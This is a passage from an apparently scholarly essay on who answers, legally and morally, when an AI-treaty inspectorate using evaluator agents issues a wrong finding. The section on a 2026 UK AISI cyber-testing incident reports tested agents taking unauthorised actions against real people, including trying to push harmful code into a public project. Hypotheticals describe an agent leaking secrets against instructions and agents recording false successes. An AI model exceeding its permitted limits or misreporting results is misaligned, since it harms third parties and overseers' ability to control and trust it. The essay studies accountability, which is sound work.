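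| The inspector signed after reading only the agent's summary | Probably a breach | Breach if the plan required her to read transcripts |

In the invented case described earlier, the inspector admitted she had not checked how people obtained the hacking program, so the state could argue that the inspectorate had breached both duties.

International law already has a general standard of care called due diligence, which varies with the size of the risk, the importance of the interests at stake and the capacity of the body concerned (Alavi Shahri and Hosseini Akbarnejad, 2026). A finding that could lead to sanctions would therefore require extensive checking. If tests with planted errors had shown that reviewers missed 36% of them and managers had changed nothing, the managers could hardly claim to have taken reasonable care. But an inspectorate that never ran such tests would avoid creating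 this evidence against itself, so it would have an incentive not to run them. The parties could remove that incentive by making the measurement of error rates part of the duty.

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement requires the Agency to avoid undue interference in a state's peaceful nuclear activities, to make independent measurements and to "take every precaution" to protect commercial secrets, but it doesn't guarantee that the Agency's conclusions will be correct. If an AI inspectorate had similar duties, leaking a model's weights would breach them more clearly than misjudging what the model could do.

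### Whether an evaluator agent's mistake is the organisation's act

An evaluator agent is probably not an "agent" under the articles. The International Law Commission defines an agent as an official or other "person or entity" that the organisation charges with carrying out, or helping to carry out, one of its functions. This definition comes from a 1949 opinion of the International Court of Justice about "any person" through whom an organisation acts, and a program holds no office and owes no duties. A lawyer might still argue that a program is an "entity".

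For most findings, it would not matter that the evaluator program isn't a legal agent. Staff choose it, give it a task and issue the result, so its output becomes the organisation's act through them. The IAEA's cameras aren't legal agents either, and the Agency could not blame a camera for a conclusion its staff drew from faulty footage. If inspectors fail to check the program's work, that failure is also the organisation's conduct.

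A gap in liability appears when an evaluator agent does harm before any person adopts its work, such as by emailing a company's secrets to a foreign government against its instructions. If a human inspector did this on duty, Article 8 would probably attribute the leak to the inspectorate even though the inspector had disobeyed. If an agent did it, the company's government would have to find a human act or omission behind the leak, such as careless access settings. If the staff had taken every known precaution, the inspectorate could argue that it had committed no act or omission.

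The reasons behind the articles count against that argument. The International Law Commission explains that denying attribution may leave outsiders with no redress. It also quotes Austria's view, from a debate on a related article, that an organisation "should not be allowed to escape responsibility by 'outsourcing' its actors". The parties to an AI agreement could settle the matter with a sentence declaring that whatever an automated system does for the inspectorate counts as the inspectorate's own conduct.

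Attribution is less clear when a state supplies both the system and the people who run it. Under Article 7, when a state body works for an organisation but still answers partly to its own government, its conduct is attributed to the organisation only if the organisation has "effective control" over that conduct. Most of the examples come from peacekeeping. In Somalia in the 1990s, several national contingents asked their home governments for orders before obeying the UN commander, and an inquiry concluded that he did not have effective control of them. In 2010 a Belgian court ruled that a Belgian commander's decision to abandon a refugee camp in Rwanda was attributable to Belgium, although he was serving in a UN mission.

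If a national AI institute runs evaluator agents for the inspectorate on its own servers, and its engineers can change the agents' instructions or stop a run, the institute's government may have effective control of the testing. That government may be a rival of the accused state. If the inspectorate's staff run the same software on the inspectorate's machines, the inspectorate has control. In both cases the finding itself is the inspectorate's once its official signs it. Article 9 also makes an organisation responsible for other people's conduct that it "acknowledges and adopts" as its own.

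Merely using the result of someone else's conduct may not amount to adopting that conduct. In 2002 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the case of a suspect whom unknown men had seized and handed to the NATO-led force in Bosnia. It held that the force had not adopted the seizure. By analogy, an inspectorate that forwarded an institute's result as an unverified anomaly might not be responsible for errors in it. Governments could still act on the anomaly, so the agreement should also say what care the inspectorate must take before circulating such a result.

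A company that only sells software to the inspectorate would probably not be its agent. A company that ran the tests on the inspectorate's instructions could be, because it would be helping to carry out the organisation's functions. The inspectorate might recover money from a supplier afterwards, but their contract could not remove the accused state's claim against either of them. Similarly, when countries lend troops to the UN, the UN accepts liability towards outsiders and can recover the cost from the lending country in cases such as gross negligence.

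### Where a state could bring a claim

Paragraph 17 of the IAEA's model agreement requires the Agency and a state to settle claims against each other over damage from safeguards "in accordance with international law", except for damage from a nuclear incident. The Agency could therefore be liable to a state, but the paragraph does not define a wrongful inspection or set an amount owed. In June 1970, while governments were negotiating the agreement, the Agency's director general wrote a note on its responsibility for safeguards. He proposed considering two remedies, restoring the earlier situation and paying compensation.

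A state could probably take a claim under paragraph 17 to the agreement's three arbitrators. But the Board's findings on diversion can't go to arbitration, and those are the decisions most likely to cause serious losses. The state couldn't sue the Agency at the International Court of Justice either, because only states can be parties to cases there.

Paragraph 17 does not cover private companies. Under a similar AI agreement, a developer that lost sales would have to ask its government to claim on its behalf or sue the inspectorate in a national court, where the inspectorate would probably have immunity.

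### Immunity does not settle who was responsible

Immunity stops governments from using their courts to control an international organisation. A national judge cannot hear the case, but the organisation may still have done wrong. The International Court of Justice drew this distinction in 1999, after companies sued a UN expert in Malaysia for defamation over remarks he made in an interview. The Court upheld his immunity but added that the UN might still have to bear responsibility for damage its agents caused. A developer that sued an inspectorate over a false finding would be making a similar complaint.

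Organisations have often kept their immunity even when the harm was severe. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a UN "safe area" that Dutch peacekeepers were guarding, and killed about 8,000 men and boys. Relatives sued the UN and the Netherlands in the Dutch courts. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the UN's immunity in 2012. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the relatives' complaint the next year, although they had no other way to pursue their claim against the UN.

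The relatives had more success against the Netherlands, which had no such immunity in its own courts. According to the International Law Commission, a Dutch appeal court held the state responsible in 2011 for the deaths of three men after their eviction from the peacekeepers' compound. The court applied the test of effective control and accepted that the same conduct could be attributed to both the UN and the Netherlands. In the relatives' case, the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the state was liable for 10% of the losses connected with the deaths of about 350 other men. It estimated that the men would have had a 10% chance of escaping if the soldiers had let them stay.

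The victims of cholera in Haiti had no state to sue in the UN's place. The disease broke out in 2010 near a camp of UN peacekeepers from Nepal and killed about 10,000 people. The UN rejected the victims' claims in 2013 as "not receivable". They sued in New York, arguing that the UN had lost its immunity by not offering them another way to settle the dispute, which a convention on its immunities requires for private-law claims. In 2016 an American appeals court ruled that the UN was immune anyway. That December Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised that the UN had not done enough about the outbreak but didn't accept legal liability. The UN sought $400 million to fight cholera and help the victims, but governments gave only a small part of it.

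*Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) shows that an organisation's immunity can be narrower. Indian villagers sued the corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies, over damage from a coal-fired power plant it had helped to finance. The United States Supreme Court held, by seven votes to one, that an American law gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments, which can be sued over some commercial activities. A lower court still dismissed the case because it was mainly about conduct in India, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2021.

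The ruling in *Jam* would probably not help the developer of a wrongly accused model. Testing models to verify a treaty is not a commercial activity, and the parties would probably give the inspectorate broader immunity in the agreement itself. They have good reason to, because otherwise a government that disliked a finding could encourage its companies to sue the inspectors at home.

On 29 May 2026, the International Law Commission adopted, at first reading, draft guidelines on what organisations should offer in return for immunity (University of Vienna, *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties*, 2026). Fife, the chair of the drafting committee, explains in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* (2026) that immunity "is to be respected" but that organisations must provide appropriate ways to settle disputes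 with private parties. These could include arbitration, and must not be arbitrary or amount to a denial of justice.

One member of the Commission, Oyarzabal (2026), objected in April that the proposals did not deal adequately with private parties' access to justice. The committee later added a phrase about the possible disparity between the two sides. The guidelines are only recommendations, and Fife stresses that they don't oblige organisations to waive immunity. A developer could cite them when arguing for arbitration, but they would not give it a right to arbitration.

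### The claim against the IAEA over its 2025 report

Some Iranian legal scholars argue that the IAEA is responsible for consequences of its 2025 reporting, including Israel's attack. Alavi Shahri and Hosseini Akbarnejad rely on Article 14, which covers an organisation that helps a state commit a wrongful act. The organisation must know the circumstances of the act, and the act must be one that would also be wrongful if the organisation committed it.

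They treat the Israeli attack as an unlawful act of aggression, since Iran had not launched an armed attack on Israel. They say the Board's resolution of 12 June gave Israel political cover, and that the Agency's detailed reports on the location of centrifuges and stocks of enriched uranium could help military planners choose targets. In their view the Agency knew, or should have known, that an attack was likely, because Israel had threatened Iran publicly and had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, though they do not claim that the Agency wanted one. They conclude that it broke its commitments to promote peace and to ensure that its assistance does not further any military purpose.

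This argument does not depend on an error in the report. If it succeeded, an inspectorate could be responsible for a true finding that another state used as a pretext for war. Saeedghaderi, Mirzamani and Tolouei, in *Analysis of the Legal Responsibility of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, also criticise the report itself as biased, poorly documented and inconsistent with earlier ones. A claim that the Agency breached a duty to report accurately would be more familiar, but they would have to show which statements were wrong. Grossi said after the attack that the Agency had no proof of an Iranian effort to build a weapon, which is compatible with his earlier statement that he could not assure the Board the programme was entirely peaceful.

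The first difficulty is showing that the IAEA breached an obligation. Its staff have to report to the Board, so withholding a finding because a government might misuse it could itself have broken the Agency's rules. The commitment on military purposes refers to "assistance provided by" the Agency, which most naturally means help such as nuclear materials and equipment. Alavi Shahri and Hosseini Akbarnejad acknowledge that it seems at first to concern material aid but argue that its purpose extends to information. They also cite the 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew of mines in its waters and did not warn passing ships. But that case concerned a duty to warn of a danger, which is nearly the opposite of a duty to withhold information.

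Intention is another problem. The scholars say that knowledge is enough, but the International Law Commission's commentary on the parallel rule for states also refers to a requirement that the helper intended to make the wrongful act easier. The help must also contribute "significantly" to the act. Israel had bombed the Iraqi and Syrian reactors without any non-compliance decision by the Board against either country. The scholars use those attacks to show that another was foreseeable, but the attacks also suggest that Israel did not need the Board's support. Israel must also have prepared much of the 2025 operation before the Board voted, because the attack began the next day.

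Most importantly, Israel made its own decision. The Board's resolution did not authorise force, and the Agency had no power to. Even when the UN Security Council authorised a military operation in Rwanda in 1994, the Secretary-General later denied that the UN was responsible for what the troops did, because they were under national command.

The IAEA might also argue that its Board, not its staff, made the decision against Iran. That defence is weak for the organisation as a whole, because the staff's report and the Board's resolution are both acts of the IAEA. An AI inspectorate likewise could not escape a claim by distinguishing between the inspector who signed a finding and the governments that voted on it.

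A state might have a narrower but stronger claim if a report disclosed more detail than the Board needed. The IAEA's model agreement lets staff give the Board specific information about a state only to the extent necessary for the Agency's work. If a report gave the exact depth of an underground hall and the Board had no use for it, the state could argue that including the depth was a breach. An AI inspectorate would face the same question about transcripts that show how to break into a particular kind of computer. But cutting too much detail would make it harder for governments to check an accusation.

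Alavi Shahri and Hosseini Akbarnejad suggest that the Agency could have reduced the detail in its public reports or added a warning to the resolution. An inspectorate could easily add a statement to every finding that the finding does not justify the use of force. Saeedghaderi and colleagues also discuss Iran's right to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Withdrawal would express Iran's lack of trust in the Agency, but it would end the inspections that might correct a wrong conclusion.

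### When member states answer for the organisation

Membership alone does not make a state responsible for an organisation's wrongful acts. Under Part Five of the International Law Commission's articles, a state may be responsible if it knowingly helps the organisation commit the act, directs and controls it, or coerces it. A state may also be responsible if it uses the organisation to get around its own obligations, if it has accepted responsibility towards the injured party, or if it has led that party to rely on its responsibility.

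If a member state lent evaluator agents to the inspectorate after secretly altering them to exaggerate the abilities of a rival's models, that state would probably be responsible. The inspectorate might be too, if it had promised to check borrowed agents and had not done so. A state that honestly voted for a mistaken non-compliance decision, following the organisation's rules, would not normally be responsible for it.

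Pressure from a large funder is harder to classify. A government might threaten to cut its contribution unless the inspectorate issued a finding. In its commentary on similar rules, the International Law Commission distinguishes control from "mere influence" and limits coercion to conduct that leaves no effective choice. An inspectorate that could refuse and lose part of its budget still has a choice, so the funder might escape responsibility. The agreement could forbid such threats, so that the accused state could complain of a breach.

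### Possible remedies

If the organisation is responsible, the articles require it to make full reparation. This can include restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation and giving "satisfaction", such as an acknowledgement or an apology. An AI agreement could also provide remedies for wrong findings that breached no obligation.

As in the invented case, the first remedy should be a correction, because it is quick and requires no admission of a breach. The inspectorate can't make other governments lift their sanctions, but the agreement could require the board to reconsider any measure that relied on the withdrawn finding. If the finding had already led to a military attack, a correction would undo very little of the harm.

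An apology costs little money, but organisations often avoid admitting legal responsibility. The UN expressed "deepest regret and remorse" over Srebrenica, and it apologised to Haiti six years after the cholera outbreak there. NATO acknowledged responsibility and expressed regret soon after it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. An inspectorate could more easily respond as quickly as NATO did if the parties agreed that nobody could use an apology as proof of liability.

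Compensation is harder to calculate. Suppose the wrong finding delayed the model's release by two months, and the model would have earned its developer $30 million a month. Those two months' earnings total $60 million, but the later test was inconclusive, so more testing might have delayed the release by a month anyway. If it would have, and half of the customers in the other month simply bought later, the error cost the developer $15 million. The articles allow compensation for lost profits that the claimant can establish, and reduce it if the claimant contributed to its own loss, for example by hiding a fault it had noticed in the test.

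Even $15 million is two and a half times the yearly cost of 40 inspectors at $150,000 each. The International Law Commission recognises that organisations often lack the means to pay full reparation, but doesn't accept this as an excuse. In the 1960s the UN paid for damage its agents had caused in the Congo, through settlements covering nationals of Belgium, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg and Switzerland.

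A compensation fund would let an inspectorate pay without first establishing a breach. At the earlier estimate of 3.6 wrong findings a year, claims of $15 million each would cost $54 million a year if every error came to light. A limit of $2 million per finding would reduce that to $7.2 million. Members, including the accused state, would pay for the fund, and the limit would leave some developers with large losses. The fund could also give managers a financial reason to avoid correct findings against companies with high sales, so it should be separate from the inspection budget. A limit in the agreement would bind its parties but not necessarily a state outside it, because Article 32 prevents an organisation from using its own rules as an excuse towards non-members.

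An arbitration clause would address the main weakness of paragraph 17, since a right to compensation is of little use if nobody can rule on the claim. The clause could let arbitrators decide whether the inspectorate had breached its duties and how much the error had cost, even after a board decision. It could also let developers bring claims directly, with a short deadline and protection for test secrets. Governments that fear losing a case may want to leave the clause out, but if they also grant the inspectorate full immunity, a wrongly accused developer would depend on the inspectorate's goodwill for compensation.

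## Which people answer for a wrong finding

Answering for a wrong finding can mean explaining it, correcting it or accepting a penalty, and different people may be responsible for each. If the inspectorate pays compensation, for example, the money comes from its member states, and the people who made the mistake may never have to explain it. Researchers have described three ways responsibility is lost or misplaced when people act through machines. They wrote about reactors, aircraft and robots, so their arguments apply to inspectors only by analogy.

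### When nobody could foresee the error

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the idea that a person is responsible for an act only if she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. A manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified takes responsibility for the result. For example, the person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house in ordinary use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

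A machine that learns may fit neither case. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from video which ground is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator gave no command to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible, and he calls this a responsibility gap. He thought society would have to either stop using learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept such gaps.

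An evaluator agent could create a similar case if it mistook an unusual reply from a practice computer for proof of a break-in. The supplier may have trained the agent by a sound method, the inspectorate may have measured its error rate, and the inspector may have followed the manual.

Matthias rejected the remedy of having an expert verify each result and take responsibility for it. His example was a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. He argued that if an expert were available wherever such a program was used, nobody would need the program. This objection is weaker for an inspectorate, which would employ experts who could check the few runs that decide a finding, but it still applies to the thousands of runs that nobody reads.

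Others deny that there is a gap, because people choose to use a machine they can't fully predict and can answer for that choice. An official who approves agents with a known error rate knows that some drafts will be wrong, even though she can't tell which. Matthias accepts part of this, allowing that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns that describing an AI system as "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind an incident. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the same article that people create agents and give them their tasks, "and so people have to take responsibility for that".

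This reply works better for explanation and repair than for blame. If the parties accepted a known error rate and everyone made the required checks, it would be unfair to punish the official for a draft that turned out wrong. She can still explain why she approved the agents, and the inspectorate can still correct the finding. Matthias notes that society already uses taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and a compensation fund would also share the cost.

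### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes the opposite danger, in which an automated system fails and people blame someone who had little control over it. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because taking the blame protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and a misleading reading suggested there was too much water, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident but had not shut down the reactor to fix it. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the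 accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that "human error" usually means operators' errors and leaves out those of designers and managers.

Rules can create a crumple zone in advance. American aviation law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although the autopilot does most of the flying. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the plane, which crashed and killed all 228 people on board. Elish argues that because the autopilot had met its standard, only the pilots could be found to have failed. An inspectorate would repeat this mistake if its manual defined an agent as working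 correctly whenever it gave an inspector the evidence and enough time to review it, because every wrong finding would then be the inspector's fault by definition.

Dismissing inspectors for signing a wrong finding would be unfair even to good ones. If 1.8% of drafts become wrong findings, as estimated earlier, an average inspector who handles five drafts a year would have about a 60% chance of signing at least one wrong finding in ten years (1 − 0.982⁵⁰). An inspectorate with this policy would lose many careful inspectors, and the rest would learn to refuse difficult findings.

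Elish also describes a case in which the public did not blame the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician typed a certain series of commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation while reporting that it had not, so technicians repeated the dose. Journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians had no way to see the fault, and that the public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the cause.

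People assigned blame much faster after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's automatic braking had been switched off. A wrong finding against a state would attract at least as much publicity, so the inspectorate should correct it immediately but wait until an inquiry has finished before blaming anyone.

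### When many people each contributed

Elish takes the "problem of many hands" from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed it among four barriers to accountability for computers. The others were bugs, blaming the computer, and companies owning software without being liable for it. Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 as an example, because so many programmers and executives had a part in it that the responsibility of key individuals became unclear.

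An inspectorate could face the same problem with a finding of 31 break-ins out of 100, where the test plan requires at least 29. Suppose two of the successes came from leftover files that an engineer should have removed, and a third came on an eleventh try, after an official had approved an agent that miscounted tries. The correct count is 28, which is inconclusive. The count would have been 29 without the engineer's mistake and 30 without the official's, so each can truthfully say that the inspectorate would have issued the same wrong finding even without their own mistake.

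The inspectorate should ask which duties each person had accepted and whether they carried them out. The engineer and the official would then both answer for their own lapses. If the inspectorate looks only for the mistake that made the difference, it will conclude that nobody is responsible.

### How review procedure affects blame

The way an expert uses a machine can change how much people blame her, even when the harm is the same. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 282 adults read about an invented lawsuit. In the case, a patient had signs of a stroke, and doctors had to rule out a brain bleed before giving a drug that would worsen one. An AI system correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered permanent brain damage.

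One group read that the radiologist looked at the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it, and 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient. The other group read that the radiologist examined the scan first without the AI and then again with its result, making the same mistake both times, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) sided with the patient. Allowing for chance, the true gap could plausibly be from about 11 to 33 percentage points. According to AJMC, the second group's share was close to that in scenarios where the radiologist used no AI.

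AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward the deliberate process of reading twice and may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. The second part fits this case badly, because the radiologist had overruled the machine. The jurors may have seen the first reading as proof of the radiologist's independent effort.

An inspector who cleared a state despite an agent's correct warning would be in a similar position. If she had recorded her own judgement before seeing the warning, other people might blame her less. That would protect a careful inspector, but it could equally protect one who had spent only a minute on the transcript. In the earlier experiment with altered AI ratings, radiologists who judged first deferred to the AI almost as often as those who saw its rating first. An inspectorate might therefore require inspectors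 to judge first because it looks responsible, without catching many more errors.

The patient's injury was the same in both versions, but fewer people supported the patient when the review looked more thorough. A wrongly accused state could lose sympathy in the same way, which is a reason to decide its compensation separately from whether the reviewer was careless. The experiment also gives inspectors a reason to fear overruling an agent, since most people in the first group sided against a radiologist who had wrongly overruled an AI.

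The participants read a short description instead of sitting through a trial. The researchers did not test whether reading twice reduces blame when the AI misses a problem. The scenario also does not cover an expert who accepts a false alarm, which is how an inspector would come to sign a wrong accusation.

### How a public testing body answered for its agents

In July 2026 UK AISI had to answer for AI agents that had acted outside a test. The agents were the models being tested, not evaluator agents working for the institute, but the institute had chosen the conditions. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs acted without permission against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The most serious attempts failed,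 and the institute found no evidence of harm.

The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines involved. They then reviewed all 122 runs with scanners and by hand. The institute notified GitHub, the code-sharing site the agents had used, helped it remove what the agents had left there, and contacted other people affected. It published its report on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

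The report also describes the institute's part. Staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. They had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and they had not reconsidered early enough whether the risk was still acceptable as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits. But agents also broke those limits in some runs where they had everything they needed.

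This is evidence against the responsibility gap, because the institute had not foreseen how severe the behaviour would be but could still identify its own decisions that made the behaviour possible. In a later inquiry, AISI (2026) went further and wrote that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Under that rule, the tester answers for weak containment even if nobody could have predicted the model's behaviour.

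The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening its controls with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It said it would work with METR on an independent review, but they were still settling the scope when the report came out. On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses of why the model behaved as it did. Neither replaces an outside review, because Anthropic was examining its own product and the institute its own test.

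The AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). Ministers can therefore question it, and Parliament can question the ministers. The incident report is written on behalf of the whole institute and does not name any official who approved the internet access. That may be sensible, because naming a junior engineer could have created a moral crumple zone. But a state accused on the basis of a faulty test would want to question a particular person, and an international inspectorate would have no minister above it. The agreement establishing the inspectorate would have to specify who must appear for questioning and before whom.

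In the worst attempt, the agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. The project's maintainer, who did not work for the institute, refused it. If the maintainer had accepted the code, newspapers might have blamed someone who had never agreed to take part in the test.

Martin told Scientific American that the common failure in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring. He thought better monitoring and clearer civil liability might fix the immediate failures in testing, but he was wary of new legislation after every incident. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, agreed that monitoring should have been running but called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice". An Anthropic spokesperson asked for stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments. A written standard that required live monitoring for tests with internet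 access would make liability clearer, because an official who allowed access without it would have broken a rule instead of making a choice that experts could defend.

### One wrong finding with five possible causes

Suppose an inquiry shows that the finding of 31 break-ins was wrong. The table lists five possible causes, with a proposal for who should answer for each. Immunity would probably protect the staff from proceedings in national courts, so most consequences would have to come from the inspectorate itself or from its contracts.

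| Cause | What went wrong | Who should answer | To whom | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad criterion | The plan counted break-ins that used a password given in the instructions | The official who approved the plan, or the parties if they had agreed to the rule | The parties and the accused state | A new rule, and a recheck of every finding that relied on the old one |
| Faulty test environment | Copies of the hidden string remained in backup files | The engineer who approved the computers, and any contractor who built them | The engineer to the head of the inspectorate, the contractor to the inspectorate | A retest, which the contractor pays for if it caused the fault |
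| Agent's error | The agent recorded successes that never happened | The official who approved that version, and the supplier if it broke its contract | The official to the head, the supplier to the inspectorate | Withdrawal of the version, a recheck of its past results, and damages from a supplier at fault |
| Careless review | The inspector signed without opening the transcripts | The inspector, and her manager if he allowed too little time | A disciplinary panel | Loss of the right to sign until she passes a blind test, and a penalty for the manager if he was at fault |
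| Political distortion | A manager hid an inspector's refusal because a large funder wanted the finding before a vote | The manager, and the head if they knew | An independent panel, which reports to all the parties | Dismissal, and publication of what happened |

A criterion can be bad even if no one was careless. If the officials considered the wording in good faith and recorded their reasons, they owe an explanation and a better rule. An official who noticed the problem with the password and kept quiet should also face a penalty. If the parties wrote the rule themselves, the governments on the board would share responsibility for the mistake they were judging, and the correction should include this.

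In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, an outside testing company, had misconfigured a test environment and mistakenly let OpenAI's agents connect to the internet, according to Shepparton News. An inspectorate that bought its practice computers from such a company would still answer to the accused state, because the state had no say in choosing the contractor. An agent could search 100 computers for copies of the hidden string in minutes, so the engineer would have little excuse for skipping that check.

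The hardest question about suppliers is when they should answer for an agent's errors. Matthias's rule for ordinary machines makes the manufacturer responsible when a machine departs from its specification, but nobody can write down everything an evaluator agent will do. A contract could specify an error rate instead. Suppose the supplier promises that the agent will record false successes in no more than 2% of cases, and the inspectorate tests it on 500 cases with known answers. An agent at the promised rate would make 10 errors on average, and would make 20 or more by chance in well under 1% of such tests. The supplier should therefore pay if the agent makes 20 errors. If it makes only eight, the supplier has kept its promise, and the official who accepted a 2% risk has to explain why that was low enough for accusations against states.

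The contract should also require the supplier to report faults that other customers find, and it should not let the supplier disclaim all liability for software it owns. A supplier that hid a known fault should pay even if the agent met the promised rate.

To judge whether an inspector was careless, the inspectorate needs a record of what she opened and how long she had. If she had the time, evidence and authority that a valid signature requires and still didn't look, she should answer for the finding personally. If she made every required check and a convincing false transcript deceived her, she should explain what she saw and keep her job. If her manager gave her half an hour for a case that needed four weeks, he deserves most of the blame.

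Political distortion may leave little trace, because a government can put pressure on a testing body without asking it to change a result. In October 2026 the Trump administration dropped a request that American developers not share new models with UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Such a request affects which models a body can test and when, but it doesn't show that anyone altered a finding. An inspectorate could record every time a government asks about an unfinished case and give the log to the independent panel. The board should not run an inquiry into political distortion alone, because the funder may be a member.

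In all five cases, the head of the inspectorate should answer to the board and the accused state by withdrawing the finding, signing the correction and taking questions. This duty comes with the post and doesn't imply personal fault, but the head is at fault if they ignored known weaknesses in the reviews or set a workload that made proper checks impossible.

Governments could still shift the blame onto the head by refusing to pay for the checks and then demanding a resignation when a finding proved wrong. The head could guard against this by telling the board in writing how many wrong findings to expect from a given budget. If the board then refused to fund more inspectors, its members would have to answer to the accused state for that decision.
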